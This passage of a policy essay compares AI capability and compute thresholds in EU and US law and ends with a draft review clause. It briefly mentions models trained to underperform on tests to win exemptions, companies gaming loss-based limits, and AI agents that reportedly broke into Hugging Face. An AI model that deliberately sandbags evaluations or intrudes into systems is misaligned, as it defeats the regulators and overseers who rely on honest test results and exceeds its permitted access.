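The planned standard on AI accuracy would become one of these once the Commission cites it under the AI Act. A researcher would then have a strong case for free access to it, and a national court could ask the Court of Justice to interpret it. Challenging the standard as too weak would be harder, because neither ruling settled whether judges can strike down a standard for its content. If the standard lets providers choose the acceptable error rate, people who read it won't find that rate there.

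### Legal limits in the United States

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids penalties under a law so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits, or that officials can enforce it however they like. The Supreme Court has tolerated more vagueness in economic rules with civil penalties, partly because a business can get advice or ask the regulator what a rule means.

A vagueness challenge to the capability thresholds in California's SB 53 would be weak. Exact figures determine which developers the law covers, the penalties are civil, and a company would have difficulty arguing that it doesn't understand a framework it wrote. "Expert-level" help with a weapon is a less exact standard, but a developer mainly has to describe how it approaches such risks.

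Fair notice is a related doctrine about how agencies enforce their rules. In 1995, a federal appeals court cancelled a $25,000 fine that the EPA had imposed on General Electric over its handling of toxic waste. The court accepted the agency's interpretation of its regulations but held that the company could not have known that interpretation beforehand.

The framework under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so there is no fine for ignoring its classified threshold. If there were, a fair-notice challenge to it would be very strong. Fair notice would have been a poor argument against the letter restricting Anthropic's models, because the letter specified what the company had to stop doing from then on. Challenging the Commerce Department's legal authority would have been better.

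Under the American nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its power to make laws, so it must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court applies this requirement loosely. In 2001, it let the EPA set air-quality limits at the level "requisite to protect the public health", without a number from Congress. A statute telling an agency to define dangerous AI capabilities would probably be upheld too.

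Biden's 2023 order was more vulnerable to the narrower argument that Congress did not intend the Defense Production Act to cover routine safety reports on AI models. Since 2024, judges have had to interpret such statutes without deferring to the agency, so a developer's challenge might have been fairly strong. But the order ended before there was a final rule to challenge.

These doctrines mostly protect companies from unexpected duties or penalties, and the public has a harder time challenging a lax test in court. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation objected that the EU's official method for measuring cigarette emissions leaves the filter's small ventilation holes open, although smokers' fingers partly cover them. In 2022, the Court of Justice upheld the law that prescribes the method, but held that the underlying standards could not bind the general public because the EU had not published them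 in the Official Journal. Sweden won its case over endocrine disruptors on the simpler ground that the Commission had missed a deadline.

### Why old measures persist

A statute can lock in a measure, as one did with the 2,000 MTOPS figure. California's 10²⁶ figure is locked in the same way, because only the legislature can change it.

Standards for voting machines froze because counties kept the equipment they had bought. Tests for AI models are less prone to this problem, since developers can run a new benchmark on an old model. The problem is more likely with high-risk AI systems, because the AI Act exempts existing designs until they change significantly.

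Habit can also lock in a rule, though this is harder to see. The 10²⁶ figure began as a stopgap in Biden's order and then spread to export controls and state laws. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes it as the standard point for additional scrutiny. None of these laws rests on evidence that danger begins at 10²⁶. Letting developers write their own safety protocols has also spread, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists such protocols among the features of an emerging global baseline. When governments copy each other's rules, companies don't have to prepare different documents for each one, but a measure that is later discredited has to be removed from several laws at once.

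University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* summarises a study that calls the EU's rules a "rigidity trap" because they are hard to change but not hard to remove. The high-risk rules partly fit this description. Parliament and the Council postponed them within about eight months of the Commission's proposal, but did not change the vague accuracy requirement. The compute threshold fits less well, because the Commission can change it without a new law, though it hasn't.

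Legal procedure explains only some of the delay. The Commerce Department could quickly raise the performance level above which computers needed an export licence because it already had a way to measure performance and manufacturers could point to lost sales. The dispute over endocrine disruptors took longer to settle because it was partly political. People harmed by a chemical are also less likely than exporters to know which rule hurt them.

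France and Germany have wanted a higher compute threshold since at least July 2025, so commercial pressure alone isn't enough to change one. The design of the review may matter more. California's Department of Technology has a deadline for reviewing its definitions but no power to change them. The European Commission can change the compute threshold, with no deadline for doing so. The EPA has both the power to revise its drinking water rules and a duty to review them every six years. An AI law could combine the same power and duty, with a much shorter interval between reviews.

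### Training compute as a weaker guide

Outdated measures make it easier for a company to arrange its product, development or location so that a stricter rule doesn't apply (regulatory arbitrage). This is a growing concern with training compute.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains why training compute was a reasonable proxy for ability. More of it reduced a model's prediction errors by a predictable amount. Officials could also count and detect it, and could restrict access to it because few companies make the chips. But a model can now also gain ability from inference, the computation done when it is used. The paper cites a report that inference takes about four times as much compute as training, and predicts that inference's share will grow. Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and ability.

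*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) goes further and argues that training compute does not determine capability for the leading models. It suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design might require only 10²⁴ in another that does more computation when in use. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The experiments by McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the effect varies a lot between tasks.

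A developer might keep its training budget small to avoid the law, or because efficient models are cheaper to build and run. Counting the strong models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP would show how many the threshold misses, but not why their developers stayed below it.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in any measure of performance, but this would be difficult to turn into a threshold. A model's total inference compute depends largely on how popular it is, and answering many easy questions doesn't make it more capable. Compute per task is closer to what regulators want to know, but customers can often choose that after the model is on sale. Unlike with training compute, developers also couldn't estimate either figure reliably before training.

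Ansari proposes adding controls on how people use models, and examines 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already use commercially, but Ansari finds that they are ready only if the provider cooperates. None of the 20 would be adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. A second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five. Monitoring individual requests would intrude on users' privacy much more than counting the operations in a training run.

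Defenders reply that compute thresholds are still a good first filter. Belfield argues that they burden few companies, because only a handful can afford the largest training runs, and each does so once or twice a year. A threshold can also trigger an audit before training starts. Ansari, who criticised the assumptions behind the EU's threshold in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still agrees that training compute is useful for screening, as long as it isn't the whole system.

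The reply is convincing about the cost to industry, provided that legislators raise the threshold as large training runs become common. But a first filter needs a second stage that can clear harmless models and catch dangerous ones the filter missed. In the EU, classification for now depends almost entirely on the compute threshold, because a company has only a narrow chance to rebut the presumption and the Commission doesn't appear to have used its power to designate a model that the presumption missed.

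### Have companies kept models out of Europe?

A company can't avoid the AI Act by moving its laboratory abroad, because the Act's duties apply to providers that put models on the EU market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may cover even models they never release publicly. Keeping a model out of Europe altogether is the surer way to avoid the rules.

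*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement about whether companies need to go that far. One view is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full EU paperwork. Companies would then have little reason to withhold models, but people elsewhere would get less information. The other view is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself. A separate European version would be expensive, so companies that sign the code would tend to follow it worldwide.

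Few other places would require those measures. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no leading AI developer. Outside the EU, none legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides the best evidence on withheld models. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, as did 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The very best models were rarely delayed. The only such delay in the EU was a 71-day wait for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though software developers there could use the model through Anthropic's API from the start.

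GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, and nine to other factors such as limited computing capacity or language support. The main regulatory cause was data protection law, particularly its effect on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or video were affected more than text models.

The UK is a useful comparison because it has similar data protection law but no equivalent of the AI Act. GovAI attributes the gap of four percentage points to the EU's stricter enforcement of data protection law and slower guidance on how that law applies to language models. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, so the data don't support blaming the compute threshold either.

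The threshold may still have an effect. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026. A company that was willing to ignore the duties in 2025 might comply now that the Commission can fine it.

A later study could compare models just above and just below 10²⁵ FLOP. If companies withheld the models above the threshold from the EU more often than those below it, but released both in the UK at similar rates, the threshold would be a likely cause. The comparison would still miss products that companies weakened or never built. In the 1990s, for example, some computer manufacturers removed capability from their products to stay below the export limit.

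GovAI found no public release that the four companies delayed or withheld from the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater obstacle to European access. The restrictions in June support this, and they had nothing to do with the EU's thresholds.

### Where the cases differ

AI changes faster than what most of the older laws regulate. A PFAS molecule is the same in 2026 as it was in 2020, so a test method that arrives late can still work. The criteria for endocrine disruptors came more than four years after the deadline and still applied to many of the same substances. An AI test that was four years late might be too easy to distinguish between the leading models. The closest older case is computer export controls, because computers also changed quickly.

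Developers can also train a model to do badly on a test, whereas a pesticide's chemistry is the same in the laboratory and in a field. This limits what AI regulators can learn from aviation, the example that *Bounding the Black Box* follows. Aviation standards allow critical functions such as flight control to fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour. The paper's proposed method for AI similarly treats failures as random and excludes deliberate attacks. The method could help with the accuracy of a braking system, but the dangerous capabilities covered by AI laws matter largely because someone might deliberately misuse them.

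The consequences of a wrong classification also differ. Identifying a pesticide as an endocrine disruptor usually removes it from the market, whereas the AI Act's upper tier adds testing and reporting duties, and California's law mainly requires disclosure. A crude measure is easier to defend when a mistake means extra paperwork for a company. The American restrictions of June 2026 were much closer to a ban, so the experience with pesticides is more relevant to them.

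Only a few companies build the most capable models, whereas water rules cover thousands of suppliers. AI regulators could therefore examine each model individually, and might manage with a less precise threshold than the EPA needs. But these large companies can also bargain over the rules more effectively than a small water supplier can.

The nine cases are also a biased sample. Each involves a measure that was missing or became outdated, so they can't show how often early legislation fails. The AI laws are too recent to show whether they prevent harm. The EPA could estimate how many illnesses its filtration rule would prevent, but nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

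## Legislating early or waiting for the instrument

Whether legislators should act before a test exists or wait for one depends on a handful of premises, and each has a serious objection.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, society can easily change its course but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The difficulty of changing course later is a reason to set AI thresholds early, while the uncertainty about harm is a reason to wait. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct.

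### The case for acting early

Laws take years to write. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the last of its high-risk rules will start in August 2028. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained in June 2026 that legislation "moves very slowly" while AI advances quickly, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If, for example, a law takes five years and a good test takes three, waiting for the test before starting the law means eight years without a rule, instead of five if both start at once.

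But legislators can move quickly when they want to. They added the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold to the AI Act in 2023, late in the negotiations. People can also draft a rule without passing it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that unless someone works out how to slow AI development now, policymakers will "reach for a flawed version tomorrow". That is a reason to draft early, but not necessarily to enact early. The better argument for enacting early is that a majority willing to pass a law may be gone by the time a test is ready. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, although one professor cited in Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation.

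The next premise is that serious harm may come before anyone can measure the abilities that cause it. Amodei supported transparency laws in 2025 but wrote in June 2026 that "now the risks are clearly here", and called for mandatory testing like that for aircraft. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that regulating AI too much would do very little harm compared with regulating it too little, and that a badly designed rule would often just slow AI down.

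An early threshold prevents harm only if it covers the right models and someone enforces it. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, citing AI agents that had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that the EU had required much of what Amodei wanted since August 2025. Those duties did not prevent the break-in. This is a weak test of the law, because the Commission had no enforcement powers until August 2026, but it shows how little a duty may achieve without enforcement. Grace's argument also fails when a threshold misses a dangerous model, because the rule doesn't slow that model.

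Supporters of early legislation can also argue that a legal duty creates funding and demand for measurement. The Joint Research Centre studied how to classify models because the AI Act needed a method. But demand doesn't guarantee a working test. The EU set its limit on total PFAS in 2020, and laboratories still have no accurate way to check it. Companies may also prefer a test that is easy to pass over one that measures well. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They propose creating a body to oversee auditors and paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

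The last premise is that revising an early rule costs less than starting late. This is plausible for a number that an official can change, but much less so for voting machines that counties have already paid for. In the United States, the premise also depends on how Congress grants the power to revise. Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to set a figure, so Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) goes too far in arguing that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' deference to them.

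The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, identifies a narrower risk, that courts could reject an agency's definition of "frontier AI". Courts want clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political significance, and defining the term might be one. A statute that relies on an agency to revise the definition later should therefore grant that power explicitly.

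### The case for waiting

Officials can't enforce a duty evenly if nobody can measure whether it applies. Even the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents has this problem because its scope is unclear, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. A company with more cautious lawyers might have reported it.

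The stronger argument for legislating early is that many duties don't depend on measuring capability. An inspector can check whether a company kept records or gave evaluators access without knowing how capable its model is. The usual argument is that courts apply vague standards such as "reasonable care" all the time and make them clearer case by case, but that takes a steady supply of cases, and there are only a few leading AI developers.

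Unclear duties may also favour companies with large legal departments. A compliance cost of $5 million a year is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.01% for one that takes in $50 billion. The larger company can also afford advisers who know how the regulator thinks. But legislators can address much of this by limiting whom and what the law covers. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, suggest exempting small businesses, giving some developers lighter duties, and lifting the duties on a model if months of use show that it adds little risk. California's revenue test already does something similar. The cost to small firms is therefore a better argument for narrow coverage than for waiting.

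The danger that a poor measure will divert effort is harder to avoid, as a recent dispute between two AI companies illustrates. Developers usually train a language model first to predict text (pretraining) and then to perform tasks such as programming, using feedback on the results (reinforcement learning). "Pretraining loss", also expressed as "perplexity", measures how badly the model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

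In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve, but identified three drawbacks to basing limits on loss. The biggest is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

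Kaplan also expects such a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. The rule could then increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Companies could also cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model could avoid using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They still think a loss limit would be useful alongside other measures.

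Training compute includes the operations used for reinforcement learning, which loss misses, but it does not reflect improvements in efficiency, which loss partly captures. A researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers loss to compute for this reason. Using both would leave fewer gaps than using either alone, but would still not measure what a finished model can do.

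### Which evidence should come first?

The final argument for waiting is that policy should rest on evidence. Rishi Bommasani and co-authors argued for evidence-based AI policy in *Science* in 2025. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) defines rigorous evidence as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods, and wants policymakers to give it particular weight. Scores that change with the scaffold and the token budget often do not meet this standard.

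Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is essential but warn that demanding too much of it before acting leads governments to neglect some risks. They compare calls for more evidence about AI with similar calls in the tobacco debate around 1965 and the fossil fuel debate around 1985, which helped industries delay regulation. Waiting for evidence before legislating is circular if companies hold most of the evidence and only a law would make them share it. They propose to begin with regulation designed to produce evidence, list 15 goals for it, and find that the EU, the United States and five other countries could all do substantially more.

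The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Bommasani accepts that evidence often arrives slowly and wants to pursue it aggressively rather than wait for it. Casper and Bommasani are both among the many co-authors of the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, though according to the paper, authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it can restrict a model, but much less about making companies disclose what they know.

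### Drafting around the missing test

Weil and colleagues say that updating is perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They want the law to name a competent body, give it money and expert help, and set regular dates for reviewing the threshold. They also recommend a purpose clause to stop that body from stretching the law. Such a clause could, for example, limit updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increase a named risk. This helps with a problem in the AI Act, which doesn't make clear whether the compute threshold should follow the leading models or a fixed level of danger. A weakness of the proposal is that the body can review the threshold without changing it.

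For the threshold, Weil and colleagues recommend using compute as a first filter, then running capability tests only on models above the compute cutoff. This saves money because officials have fewer models to test. But legislators don't have the capability tests, and without them the compute filter becomes the whole rule, as it largely has in the EU.

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large AI developers instead of particular models, much as governments regulate banks and insurers. A draft statute by Ball sets one trigger at an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States over the previous year. It counts users across similar products and affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting a service in two. Auditors can check user counts and revenue, and neither measure becomes obsolete when training methods improve.

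However, a company's size is a poor guide to what its models can do. A laboratory that builds a powerful model and uses it only for its own research has no outside users. Weil and colleagues prefer compute thresholds for a similar reason. They think the distinctive risks come from the models rather than from who makes them. Ball's draft also leaves capability thresholds to the developer's own safety framework, so it has the same gap as California's law.

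Legislators could also start by requiring disclosure and access, then add duties tied to a capability level once there is evidence to set one. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors secure access to the inside of models, training processes, records of how companies use their computing power, and staff. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them are no longer true, which suits models that change every few weeks.

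*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. This would give regulators something they could measure. In an example disclosure, 64% goes to research on making models more capable. A later rule could cap that share, and Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself, by a year. Someone would still have to decide what counts as capabilities research, since a project to make models more reliable might reasonably be classified either way.

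The general weakness of disclosure is that a company can publish alarming results and release the model anyway if legislators never add the second set of duties.

Bommasani found no established process for reaching scientific consensus on AI policy and suggests that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, should run one modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPCC authors reach conclusions through repeated discussion instead of votes, use standard terms for degrees of uncertainty and record dissent. A similar process for AI could establish, for example, whether a hacking test separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

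The process would have to be much faster than the IPCC, its model, which has produced six main reports in 37 years. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies, a problem Bommasani acknowledges but thinks the conference can manage. Even perfect agreement about a test wouldn't determine how much risk the public should accept. The dispute over weak endocrine disruptors lasted for years partly because it was about how much risk to accept.

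### What could trigger Amodei's proposed law?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation on leading AI developers. Companies would assess risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test models, and the government could block both training and release. Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access close to an employee's.

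The fourth principle would limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help improve its successors. The fifth would block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Some of these triggers are ready to use, but the ones that matter most are not:

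| Trigger | What an inspector could check today | What still needs a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A company is at or near the frontier | Compute and revenue | How near is near enough |
| Training or internal use begins | The date | Whether the model counts as "frontier" |
| Evaluators lack proper access | Their accounts, permissions and desks | Little |
| A model poses an "unacceptable risk" | Some test results | Almost everything |
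| A new model has "significantly greater capabilities" | Benchmark scores, where tests are not saturated | How large a gain is significant |
| Capability has outrun safety | Some test results | Both quantities and how to compare them |

The 60-day waiting period is easy to count, but it starts only if the model is significantly more capable, which is a matter of judgement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for models that advance the frontier, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*, and currently decides which models qualify. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the 60-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That estimate is very uncertain and assumes the wait would apply to every improvement. Legislators could remove the hardest judgement by applying the wait to every improvement, or to every model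 above a compute threshold, though both would delay some harmless models.

Amodei wants a well-defined process so that officials don't block models through "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power to block but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the state of the science. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so companies and auditors would end up arguing over unprincipled judgements under pressure to continue. This objection also applies to the fifth principle. I think it is right about the science, but it isn't a reason to delay the access and reporting duties, which could start now.

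### A draft clause

A legislature that wanted to act before there was a test could combine several of these ideas in one clause:

1. A developer must publish safety test results, report serious incidents and give outside evaluators access for every model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations.
2. By 1 March 2028, and every year after that, the agency must decide whether to keep this number, change it or replace it with a capability test. It must publish its reasons. It may adopt a test only after two independent laboratories have used it on the same models and reached the same classifications.
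3. If the agency misses the date, the number halves that day. It can't fall below 2.5 × 10²⁵ in this way.
4. A developer may show at any time that its model is clearly weaker than a published list of reference models. The agency must answer within 60 days, or the model is exempt from everything except incident reporting until it does. The agency may use the same kind of evidence to include a model below the number, and the developer may contest it.

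The interim numerical threshold provides a rule until the test exists, a gap that the 2026 executive order left open. It imposes light duties because it is a crude measure. If it covers a harmless model, the developer has extra work but can still sell the model.

The review date is meant to prevent another outdated threshold like the 2,000 MTOPS limit on computer exports. The two-laboratory condition protects against the EU's mistake with total PFAS, where publishing guidelines was enough for the limit to apply.

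The default halves the training-compute threshold each time the agency misses its deadline. When the European Commission missed its deadline on endocrine disruptors, the interim criteria stayed in force unchanged. If the threshold lapsed or rose after a missed deadline, companies would gain from delay. Halving it gives developers a reason to press for a decision on time, and lowering the threshold makes sense if smaller training runs are producing stronger models. The drawback is that an agency that wanted wider coverage could get it by doing nothing, so the threshold stops falling after two missed deadlines.

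Rebuttal corrects the errors that come with any compute threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the agency then misses its first deadline, so the threshold falls to 5 × 10²⁵ and the model is covered. If the model is weak because of poor data, the developer can submit test results and get an answer within 60 days. Under the AI Act, the developer would have had to make its case when it first notified the Commission. Evaluators with access could repeat the tests, which makes it harder to get an exemption by having the model perform badly on purpose. But a strong distilled model could stay below even the floor, and it would then be covered only if the agency used its power to include it.

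A review clause can't force an agency to review the threshold well. American presidents submitted thin analysis when they were required to report on computer exports, and an agency could keep the threshold at 10²⁶ every year with a page of vague reasons. Legislators could make that harder by requiring each decision to list the strong models that fell below the threshold and the weak ones that fell above it. They would also have to fund the staff to find those models.
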